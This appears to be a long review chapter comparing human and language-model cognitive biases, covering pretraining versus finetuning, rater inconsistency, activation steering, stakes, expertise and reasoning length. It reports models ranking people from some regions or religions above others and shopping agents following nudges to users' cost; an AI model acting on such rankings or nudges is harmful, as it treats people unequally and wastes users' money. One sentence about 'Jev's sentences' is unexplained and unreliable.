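In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) returned to the question of whether biases come from pretraining or finetuning by swapping the tuning data of two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's had tuned it on Flan, which contains more than 1,000 language tasks with answers. The researchers tuned each model on both collections, three times each with different random seeds. They then scored every tuned model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the tests by Malberg and colleagues, giving each a profile of 32 scores. Models tuned on the same collection should have similar profiles if the biases come from the tuning data, while models that started from the same base should have similar profiles if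 the biases come from pretraining.

Pretraining mattered more than the tuning data. Bias profiles of models with different bases were on average 12 percent further apart than those of models that shared a base. The difference was only 4 percent when models were grouped by tuning data, and about 1 percent when they were grouped at random. The pattern is real but weak, since grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03 on a standard measure of how cleanly items fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1.

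The result was clearer for two biases, the certainty effect and one form of belief bias. The original tuning shifted T5 toward the human pattern on both and shifted OLMo away from it. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most of the T5 models still moved toward the human pattern and most of the OLMo models still moved away from it. Both models had scored close to zero before tuning, so pretraining seems to have determined the direction in which tuning shifted them. This also reconciles the two studies, since tuning can strengthen a bias without determining its direction.

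Both base models learned from text that people wrote, but one of them ended up with the reverse of two human biases. Pretraining can therefore produce a bias that doesn't copy human behavior, so the result doesn't prove that models absorb human biases from human text.

"Pretraining" here also includes differences in model size and design, since T5 and OLMo differ in these as well as in their text. To save computing power, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, but versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully tuned showed the same grouping by base model. None of the researchers' own tuning involved RLHF or long training on graded tasks, which now make up much of post-training, so the relative influence of pretraining and post-training could differ in current models. Some biases were near zero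 with one random seed and strong with another, so a single tuned model is an unreliable guide to what a training method produces.

### Ratings from inconsistent people

Ratings could pass the raters' own sensitivity to wording on to models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In one public collection, a rater gave the same routine chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

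Random jumps like these would mostly cancel out across many raters. But the less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be partly arithmetic, because a person who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

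Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the inconsistency affects the reward models that learn from such ratings. Reward models do pick up biases about style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and similar automatic judges preferred structured answers 89.5 percent of the time, and traces biases of this kind to imbalances in the answers that raters had chosen. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how raters' state when they judge could systematically shift their ratings, so that the reward model learns the shift along with the preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to a rating when the rater was probably relying on a mental shortcut.

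For models to learn the framing effect in the disease problem from raters, raters would have to prefer answers that recommend the sure program when the prompt mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths. That is plausible given how people choose, but none of these studies tested it.

### Inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers can read and change these activations. The anchoring study with newly written questions used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers ran a question normally, ran it again with the input corrupted, and copied single activations from the first run into the second to see which ones restored the original answer.

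The activations for the anchor number and for the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the model's middle layers, and no more than those for the words naming the subject of the question. The researchers call the effect shallow. They think it arises while the model is still combining neighboring word fragments into meanings, before anything that resembles weighing evidence. This would explain why irrelevant numbers can move an estimate, and it looks more like an automatic association than a copied human judgment. However, the tracing covered only ten questions on one small model. Retraining the model on its own unanchored answers cut the share of anchored questions only from 34.7 to 33.3 percent.

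Valencia-Clavijo took a simpler approach and measured how much the anchor sentence contributed to the probability of each possible answer, averaged over all combinations of the other parts of the prompt. Some models' answers moved clearly toward the anchor without a matching change in the anchor sentence's contribution.

*CogBias* looked for directions in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B that correspond to biases. The researchers prepared pairs of prompts, one encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other warning against it, and took the average difference between the resulting activations as the direction of the bias. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Steering the model by subtracting a multiple of the direction while it answered reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent.

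The researchers' own checks cast doubt on whether they had found the bias and turned it down. Subtracting a random direction also reduced the bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 percent better. Steering against biases of judgment, the group that includes anchoring, lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by 19 points. Steering may therefore reduce biased answers simply by disrupting the model's processing. The classifier may also have detected the advice in the prompt rather than the bias. In an earlier version of the experiment, it scored above 99 percent just by detecting whether a warning was present. The experiment therefore can't show where the biases came from, or even that each bias has a distinct place in the model.

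### How models weigh price and quality

Choices can also be evidence of the process that produced them. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) wrote a large set of new shopping questions that no model could have memorized, and gave them to twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each question offered a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam, and was preceded by a sentence that described the purchase as either a treat or a routine errand.

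They drew their predictions from a theory of human choice in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making and then weigh its features accordingly. On this theory, a shopper buys the premium jar if α_Q(q₁ − q₀) > α_P(p₁ − p₀), where q₁ − q₀ is the difference in quality, p₁ − p₀ is the difference in price, and α_Q and α_P are the weights the shopper gives to each. Thinking of jam as a treat should raise α_Q relative to α_P.

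All twelve models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so. Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and qualities slightly to estimate how much weight models gave to each, using the ten models whose answer probabilities they could read. The treat wording made a model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and wording. In 62 percent, only one sensitivity changed as predicted, and in 12 percent neither did. If each weight had moved up or down at random, both would have changed as predicted in about 25 percent of combinations.

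The models therefore reproduced the human shift in choices, but not the change in weights that is supposed to cause it in people. This fits the version of the imitation objection on which models copy what people choose, but it doesn't support the idea that they have also acquired people's way of choosing. However, Sun and colleagues did not give these questions to people, and instead took the human pattern from the theory and from earlier studies of shoppers. The shift in choices also isn't a mistake in itself, since being in the mood for a treat is a fair reason to buy better jam.

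## Whether biases shrink with real stakes, expertise and experience

We might expect an agent with goals to correct a bias that keeps it from getting what it wants. If people do this and models don't, the imitation objection becomes stronger, because there is no reason for a copied habit to weaken when it leads to worse results. If people don't do it either, a model's persistent biases are poor evidence that it has no goals. Many economists have expected people to correct their biases. They suspect that biases are strong in laboratories, where volunteers lose nothing by answering carelessly, and fade when the money is real, when the person choosing is a professional, or when someone has made the same kind of choice many times.

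### Very large payments

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether higher stakes reduce biases among 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses worth more than a month's income. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different kind with one. A correct answer earned a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000. The median student earned about 12,000 shillings a month.

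The questions covered anchoring, base rates, the Wason card task and the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. Students offered the large bonus took 39 percent longer to answer than students offered the small one. The table shows whether this improved their answers, and by how much.

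| Task | Correct, small bonus (%) | Correct, large bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 38 | 48 |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 11 | 8 |
| Base rates, given as counts with a diagram | 25 | 33 |
| Card task with numbers and colors | 19 | 14 |
| Card task about a legal drinking age | 59 | 62 |

Only the improvement on the reflection test was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, each student used the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth to compute an obviously meaningless number, near either 20 or 80. They then estimated quantities such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Raising this anchor by 10 raised the estimates by about 4.9 with the small bonus and 5.1 with the large one.

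Before seeing the results, 68 economists and students of experimental economics predicted that performance would rise by about 25 percent with each increase in payment. Enke and colleagues think the students tested didn't know how to think about the problems, rather than lacking motivation. An extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering it correctly. The reflection test may be the exception because people can solve it by distrusting their first answer and checking it. The anchoring result also counts against the theory that people anchor to save time and mental effort, which predicts less anchoring when accuracy pays better.

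Enke and colleagues chose problems with correct answers, so they tested neither the framing effect nor loss aversion. They point out that larger payments do change people's attitudes to risk and lead them to bargain more selfishly. The framing effect might therefore depend on the stakes even though anchoring doesn't.

There is less evidence on framing with real consequences. A 2009 field experiment by Simon Gächter and colleagues, described in Simply Psychology's *Framing Effect*, varied the wording of the registration fee for a conference of experimental economists. Some people read that they would get a discount for registering early, and others that they would pay a penalty for registering late, with the same amounts in both cases. Among doctoral students, 93 percent registered early under the penalty wording and 67 percent under the discount wording. The wording made no clear difference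 among senior economists. So framing can affect real payments, even among people who study such effects. But the sum was modest, and the senior economists' consistency could reflect either their knowledge or their larger salaries.

In other cases, wording seems to change opinions more than plans. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food in which positive wording had a large effect on people's attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on their intentions (d = 0.05).

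Professional golf offers a test of loss aversion with a lot of money at stake. A golfer's prize depends on the total number of strokes over a tournament, but each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need. A putt for par avoids a loss relative to that number, while a putt for birdie, one stroke fewer, secures a gain. Both putts are worth one stroke. In 2011 Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer analyzed more than 2.5 million putts and found that professionals made birdie putts about two percentage points less often than comparable par putts. They concluded that golfers concentrate harder when trying to avoid a loss. The effect is small, but it appeared among highly practiced players competing for large prizes. Because the study included no low-stakes games, it can't show whether the effect would be larger in them.

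### Physicians, judges and traders

The best-known test of experts on framing is the lung cancer problem, which Barbara McNeil and colleagues introduced in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery is more dangerous at first but gives a better chance of surviving five years. According to Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer*, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years.

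All three groups found surgery much more attractive when they read how many people lived than when they read how many died. *Puzzle*, a page from Statistics.com, reports that 84 percent chose surgery when told that 90 percent of patients survived the first month, and 50 percent chose it when told that 10 percent died. GPT-4 showed a much wider gap on a version of the same problem.

Physicians presumably know that 90 percent survival means 10 percent mortality, yet the wording still affected their choices. In the disease problem, survival wording pushes people toward the safe option, but here it pushed physicians toward surgery, which might kill them within weeks. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) calls this a reversal of the classic pattern. It suggests that the physicians were reacting to the mention of deaths during surgery, and that the curve in prospect theory had little to do with their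 choices. They were imagining themselves as patients, so the study doesn't show that they would recommend different treatments to real patients.

The evidence on judges mostly concerns anchoring. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments by Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. In one, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. In another, junior lawyers determined the demand by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Seventy-nine percent of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision. In both experiments, participants who got the higher number gave longer sentences.

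Imperatrice and colleagues compared Jev's sentences with the average sentences of junior lawyers, which give an anchoring index of about 0.42, typical of ordinary people answering trivia questions. According to Englich, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in being more certain of their decisions.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) gives a possible reason why people can be influenced by a number they know is meaningless. After being given a high number, participants more easily thought of arguments against the defendant. A judge may sincerely set the number aside but still weigh facts that came to mind partly because of it.

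Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries on hypothetical cases. They found anchoring, and also that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. Since 24 months is two years, this is close to a pure framing effect. A meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki supports the finding that prominent numbers influence damages and prison terms, though how strongly depends on several factors. The decisions in these experiments have no real consequences for defendants. In real court files, judges' sentences also follow prosecutors' demands closely, but a real demand carries information about the case, so following it may be reasonable.

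Financial traders showed a stronger bias than students in a 2005 experiment by Michael Haigh and John List. In each round, 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students could each stake up to 100 units on a gamble that lost the stake two times in three and otherwise won two and a half times the stake. The gamble is profitable on average, and three rounds at the same stake lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens 8 times in 27. A loss-averse person should therefore bet less when results arrive one at a time than when they arrive in blocks of three. Students staked about 51 units when they saw every result and 62 when they saw results in blocks. Traders staked about 45 and 75 in the same two conditions.

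Experts may be no better than others because their expertise is in something else, such as law or markets. Skill with numbers is closer to what the disease problem requires. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, gave 108 students an eleven-question numeracy test and five problems modeled on the disease problem. The students rated their preference on a seven-point scale from the sure option to the gamble. Loss wording moved the less numerate half toward the gamble by 0.95 points and the more numerate half by 0.65, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

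Numeracy made more difference when the students rated the sure option by itself. On the three problems that had produced a framing effect, the wording changed the rating by 1.27 points among the less numerate, on a scale from −3 to 3, and by 0.40 among the more numerate. The two groups' choices showed a similar bias, but the more numerate students' choices followed almost entirely from how they had rated the two options, while the wording had an additional effect on the others' choices. Most of the students scored well on the numeracy test, so a sample with more people who struggle with arithmetic might show a clearer difference.

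### Practice and feedback

The evidence that experience reduces bias is stronger than the evidence for money or professional status, at least for the endowment effect, the reluctance to part with what one already owns. In a field experiment at a sports-card show, published in 2003, John List gave people one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half of them should have swapped. About 45 percent of professional dealers did, compared with 23 percent of ordinary collectors. Among the collectors, frequent traders swapped about as readily as dealers, and the rest hardly ever did.

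Frequent traders may be people who already felt little attachment to their possessions, in which case trading didn't remove the effect. List ran another experiment to separate the two explanations and concluded that experience itself caused a good part of the reduction. Experience also reduces attribute framing. Kühberger cites work in which labels such as "lean" or "fat" had less effect, or none, once people had tried the product.

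*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, a study from Argentina, reports that lessons in probability and sampling partly reduced several framing effects among students and residents, though attribute framing was among the hardest to reduce. The participants answered the same questionnaire before and after the lessons, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

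Feedback can also replace one bias with another. People who read the probabilities tend to give too much weight to rare events, while people who learn them by choosing repeatedly and seeing what happens tend to give rare events too little. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. In some experiments, people who learned from outcomes even took more risks with gains than with losses, the reverse of the usual pattern.

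### Wanting the right answer and still missing it

The Nairobi students worked longer for the 13,000 shillings, so they clearly wanted the money, but their estimates still followed their phone numbers. Their bias was not due to a lack of effort, which is a problem for the view that a bias shows an agent doesn't care about the result.

Biases persist among traders betting money, golfers playing for prizes and doctoral students paying their own conference fees, even though the biases work against these people's goals. This strengthens the parity argument at a weak point, because these cases are harder to dismiss than the classic framing experiments. A critic could say that the students in those experiments had no reason to think hard about an imaginary disease, so their answers are not evidence of how they pursue things they want.

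The same evidence weakens the case for testing whether a model has goals by checking whether it corrects a bias when the stakes rise. People usually keep their biases in that situation, so a model that does the same is behaving as they do, and a model that drops the bias hasn't given much evidence of goals either. Yechiam and Tarabeih's models copied other people's preferences less often as copying became expensive. This was more sensible than how the Nairobi students handled their anchors, but it hardly makes the models better candidates than the students for having goals.

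Higher stakes reliably raised people's effort, whether or not the extra effort improved their answers. This suggests a different test of a model: whether it does more to bring about an outcome when that outcome matters more to it. A biased model could still pass, but the test requires something that could count as a stake for the model.

### What could be at stake for a model

Promising a model $100 for a correct answer only adds a sentence to the prompt, because the model will never receive the money and couldn't spend it. An experiment that finds such a promise leaves a framing effect unchanged therefore doesn't test real stakes. The Nairobi experiment did, because Enke and colleagues used a laboratory with a strict rule against deception and sent every payment within a day.

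Promises of payment are arguably only words for people too. Kühberger (2001), in *Why use real and hypothetical payoffs?*, argues that researchers can study decisions with imaginary payments because decision making "is hypothetical to its very core". Someone choosing between two gambles always compares outcomes that haven't happened. This is a good reason to take questionnaires seriously, but it only partly applies to models. A student who imagines 13,000 shillings has spent money before and expects to do so again, while a model has read a great deal about money and most promises of payment in its prompts are false.

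Training rewards have real effects because they change the model's parameters, but they shape later versions of the model rather than compensate the current one. Success at the task itself is a better candidate for a real stake. If a coding agent's program fails its tests, the agent has missed the result it was working toward, even if no one promised it a reward. Any financial loss, however, falls on the user. Researchers can also use outcomes that a model says it prefers, such as donations or lives saved, and test whether it acts on those preferences. Experiments so far have used points in a game, stated preferences and purchases made for a user.

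### A hundred choices with feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave models the kind of repeated choice that people learn from. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between options A and B 100 times, and after each choice they saw how many points both options had given. In one set-up, the earlier results stayed in the conversation. In the other, every new prompt also included a complete list of them. Each of 110 people did one of the same four tasks. The table shows the share of choices that went to the option with the higher average payoff. The range for models covers both models in both set-ups.

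| Option A | Option B | Better on average | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1, or −10 one time in ten | A | 29 | 10–26 |
| Always 0 | −1, or 10 one time in ten | B | 28 | 14–49 |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 whenever A pays 6, otherwise 0 | B | 91 | 59–96 |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 whenever A pays 0, otherwise 0 | B | 65 | 50–61 |

In the first two tasks, people and models both neglected the rare event, and most of the models neglected it more. They reached these averages by different processes. The rule of picking whichever option gave the better result last time matched 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices, depending on the model and set-up, and 67 percent of people's. In the first task this rule picks the gamble nine times out of ten. After a loss of 10 points, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. People were least wary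 three rounds after such a loss, then grew more wary again for about a dozen rounds. Horowitz and Plonsky think people were looking for patterns in the results.

People also had an odd habit that the models lacked. After avoiding the gamble, they were more likely to take it in the next round if it had just lost 10 points (58 percent) than if it had gained 1 (48 percent), as though any surprise were a reason to switch. A system that copied human behavior in detail would presumably reproduce such habits, but people seldom write down their choices round by round, so pretraining text may contain few examples of them.

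The first two tasks are weak tests of whether higher stakes correct a bias, because always choosing the worse option loses only a tenth of a point per round on average. The third is a better test. Option B never gives fewer points than A and gives a third more whenever either gives any, so a chooser that wanted points only had to notice this. Gemini with the full list of results chose B 96 percent of the time, but the rate was only 59 to 77 percent in the other three combinations, and giving GPT-4o mini the complete record didn't close the gap. This looks more like trouble keeping track of results than indifference to points, and the researchers suggest that predicting the next word may lead models to favor recent text. Both were small models from 2024, and an agent that could run a line of code to average the results would probably do much better. The people also had a reason to care about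 points that the models lacked, since a higher score raised their chance of a cash bonus.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

In 2026, researchers tested directly whether models put more effort into outcomes they say they prefer. They first asked seven recent models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. Saving more lives ranked above saving fewer, and elephants ranked above cockroaches, but some rankings were disturbing and placed people from some regions or religions far above others.

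The researchers then gave the models writing tasks (persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese). They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a certain outcome would follow if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three other models compared the two texts, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

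No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when the outcome was one it preferred. A stronger preference for one outcome over another didn't help either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. The models could write better, since telling them to make the greatest possible effort improved the writing on all four tasks, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved the essays and grant summaries.

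Models wrote worse on average when winning would fund something plainly harmful, such as weapons aimed at an ethnic group, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. The outcome described in the prompt could evidently affect the quality of their work, so a failure to notice outcomes can't explain why they didn't work harder for good ones.

This is the opposite of the Nairobi result, where the stakes changed effort but not answers to most questions. It is the best evidence so far that choices between described outcomes can be orderly without motivating anything. The researchers conclude that we should assume these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do. Their case would be stronger with a human comparison group, because a professional translator might also work equally well for a favorite charity and one they don't care about. The models may also have thought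 the prize was fictional. The researchers doubt this, because harmful prizes in the same prompts had an effect and the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. But a model trained to avoid assisting harm might hold back even if it thought the scenario was invented, whereas an invented reward would give it no reason to try harder.

This result may be compatible with *Value Leakage*, in which models shaded their estimates to help good causes, despite the apparent conflict. Nudging a number toward one side of a threshold is easy, whereas writing a better essay requires improvements throughout the text. If training made models reluctant to help bad causes, that would also explain part of both results, even if the models had no desire to help good ones.

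### Agents that choose for a user

Models that shop for users face something closer to real stakes, because a poor purchase wastes the user's money. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh used a game in which a player chooses among several options and can spend points to uncover their features. They added nudges, which steer a choice by changing how options are presented without forbidding any of them. Examples include a preselected default, a suggestion or a highlighted feature. Models followed the nudges much more often than people did. Some models also uncovered far too many features, while others chose without uncovering any. Giving the models examples of human play made their choices more human-like but didn't remove their sensitivity to nudges.

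Similar effects appear in simulated online shops. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had models choose among products on a page while they shuffled the products' positions and changed their prices, ratings and labels. Moving a product changed how often models bought it, and the favored positions differed between models. Models also tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favor those with a badge from the platform.

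Some of these shifts are reasonable for an agent trying to serve its user, because a badge can be evidence of quality and a default may be what most buyers want. A product's position on a shuffled page gives no information about its quality, but choosing by position does the user little harm when the products are nearly equal in value. Following a nudge is a more serious failure when it leads to a clearly worse purchase, such as a default that costs twice as much as an identical item beside it.

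An experimenter could measure this by raising the price of the default step by step and recording when the agent stops accepting it. The Nairobi results suggest recording effort as well. People look at more houses before buying one than they do kettles, and an agent that aims to spend its user's money well should also open more pages and compare more offers when the purchase is larger, even if it still favors whatever appears at the top of the list.

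## Whether slower reasoning removes the biases

The Nairobi students took longer over their answers when the bonus was large, but the extra time clearly helped only on the cognitive reflection test. Many psychologists would have expected it to help more widely, because they attribute framing, anchoring and similar biases to quick judgments that careful thought can correct. If they are right, reasoning at length before answering should also remove language models' biases, but so far it has removed only some of them.

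### The bat, the ball and two kinds of thinking

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test to measure the ability or disposition to reflect on a question and resist the first answer that comes to mind. It has three items. The best known is the bat-and-ball problem, which the Nairobi students saw in shillings. In dollars, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x is 5 cents, not the intuitive 10 cents. The other two items also have tempting wrong answers. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, not 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47, not day 24.

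The usual explanation is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into System 1 (fast, automatic and effortless) and System 2 (slow, deliberate and tiring). On this account, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and people who answer correctly have used System 2 to check it. Framing would work the same way. The word "saved" would make the sure program attractive at once, and only someone who stops to think would notice that 400 people will still die.

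Critics doubt that the two systems separate so neatly. Some people may see the right answer immediately, and others may reach a wrong one after thinking hard. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, cite an analysis in which people gave the tempting wrong answer faster than the right one on only the bat-and-ball item, and not by much. The test also requires arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making*, concluded that it probably predicts good decisions more because it measures skill with numbers than because it measures the habit of checking.

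### Whether reflective people resist framing

Frederick found that scores on the reflection test predict the kinds of choices that prospect theory describes, but the evidence on framing is mixed. Mandel and Kapler tried to predict susceptibility to framing from the test and questionnaires on open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and confidence with numbers. They asked 190 students, and then 316 people online, to imagine that a $600 investment had gone bad. Participants chose between a gamble and a sure option, which was described as either keeping exactly $200 or losing exactly $400. None of the measures predicted whose choices would fit the framing effect.

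Their measure was crude because each person saw only one version. Someone who would take the sure option under either wording counts as susceptible in the gain group and as resistant in the loss group. But *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* counted each participant's frame-inconsistent choices and also found no correlation between that count and any of five scales of thinking style and attitude to risk.

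Making people think about a choice has reduced framing effects more than selecting people who enjoy thinking. In experiments that Mandel and Kapler describe, the framing effect disappeared when people had to justify their choice in writing, and shrank when they listed the advantages and disadvantages of each medical treatment. In another experiment, people who enjoy thinking were more consistent than others when they saw both versions of a problem, but not when they saw only one. This makes sense because reflection can reveal a conflict between two answers, but a person who has given only one answer has no conflict to notice.

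If careful thought reduces framing effects, distraction should increase them. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested this with 1,648 people who talked to a chatbot before working through classic choice problems. In the simple conversation, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the demanding one, it described a series of artists partly by comparison with each other (the fourth played as many shows as the second, for the same pay as the third) and asked the person to remember the last one.

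The framing effect on a version of the disease problem was 0.21 after the simple conversation and 0.73 after the demanding one, measured by Cohen's h, which expresses the difference between two percentages. When choices are near an even split, these values correspond to gaps of about 10 and 36 percentage points. A message about the environmental benefits of public transport also had more influence after the demanding conversation, although that message adds a reason and doesn't only reword the options. The effect of describing a restaurant's distance in miles or minutes didn't grow. Status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, was equally strong after both conversations in a budgeting problem and absent after both in an investment problem.

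Pilli and Nallur also asked models to predict each person's choice from that person's details and conversation. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4 models showed the same increase in the framing effect after the demanding conversation. The models had evidently learned how distraction changes human choices, but this doesn't mean that keeping track of artists strains a model.

### Trick questions and the first chatbots

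Early results from giving models the reflection test were encouraging. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. The original three items were probably in the training text, so the researchers wrote 150 new versions. One of these, given in an earlier version of the paper (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*), describes a rice cooker and a food processor that cost $200 together, with the food processor costing $40 more. The rice cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 answered $160.

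The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often, and the largest GPT-3 models gave it more often than people did. ChatGPT rarely made this mistake.

| Who answered | Correct (%) | Tempting wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28 | 29 |
| People | 38 | 55 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
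| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88 | 10 |

Most of ChatGPT's answers included a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps written before the answer. To test how much this mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues prompted it in GPT-3 and blocked it in the ChatGPT models. When told to use algebra, GPT-3 wrote out steps every time. It made the tempting mistake much less often, but its other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 percent because it often handled the algebra badly. When told to give the shortest possible answer, the ChatGPT models wrote no steps, yet ChatGPT-4 lost only 7 points and ChatGPT-3.5 did no worse.

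So written reasoning helped, but it can't explain most of the improvement. ChatGPT-4 usually answered correctly without writing out its reasoning, like a person who has seen many such puzzles. GPT-3 could learn to do this within a single prompt. Its accuracy on puzzles about doubling rose from 12 to 92 percent after seven solved examples, since the answer is always the total time minus one unit. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that later models may have seen enough similar puzzles in training to solve these from memory. Changing the numbers or names doesn't rule this out if the form stays the same. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) changes names, among other things, in well-known questions to test for contamination.

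### What reasoning models keep

Developers now train many models to write a long chain of thought before every answer, and users can often limit its length. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used these limits to test whether more reasoning reduces bias. He tested seven models on 30 management scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, with limits from zero to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments).

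The limits didn't work as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more when allowed more, but averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 often exceeded theirs. Kraishan therefore compared the biases with the number of tokens each model actually wrote.

The reasoning models were no less biased than matched models answering without reasoning, and no model's bias reliably fell as its reasoning lengthened. Anchoring shifted all seven models' answers in the same direction as people's, by an average of 16 percent of the answer scale. Framing shifted answers in the opposite direction from people's, by an average of 34 percent of the scale. Loss aversion, confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) and the tendency to put more into a failing plan were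 also reversed in every model, but five scenarios per bias were too few to make these results reliable.

The backward framing effect is surprising, because Malberg and colleagues found a clear human-like effect with the same collection in 2024. Kraishan suggests that heavy training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutral. The backward effect could also come from the five scenarios or from how the score handles reversed answer scales. In either case, the answers still depended on the wording. The longest reasoning averaged about 3,400 tokens, so the results don't cover models that reason for much longer.

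These results seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, whose reasoning models hardly reacted to gain and loss wording. Kraishan also cites work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models did, but were no better at resisting other biases. The type of question probably explains some of the difference. Ge and colleagues gave models gambles with stated amounts and probabilities, which a model can compare by arithmetic. Arithmetic can't settle how a manager should allocate a budget, so a longer chain of thought lets the model discuss the options at greater length without resolving the question. This resembles the earlier split between beliefs and preferences, in which stronger models were more accurate on questions with a right answer and more human-like on the rest.

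### Reasoning and the rules of expected utility

A choice between gambles has no right answer until someone says what the chooser wants, but a set of choices can still be consistent or inconsistent. Expected utility theory requires consistency of four kinds:

- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
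- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing the average of some utility function u, preferring gamble L to gamble M exactly when E[u(L)] > E[u(M)].

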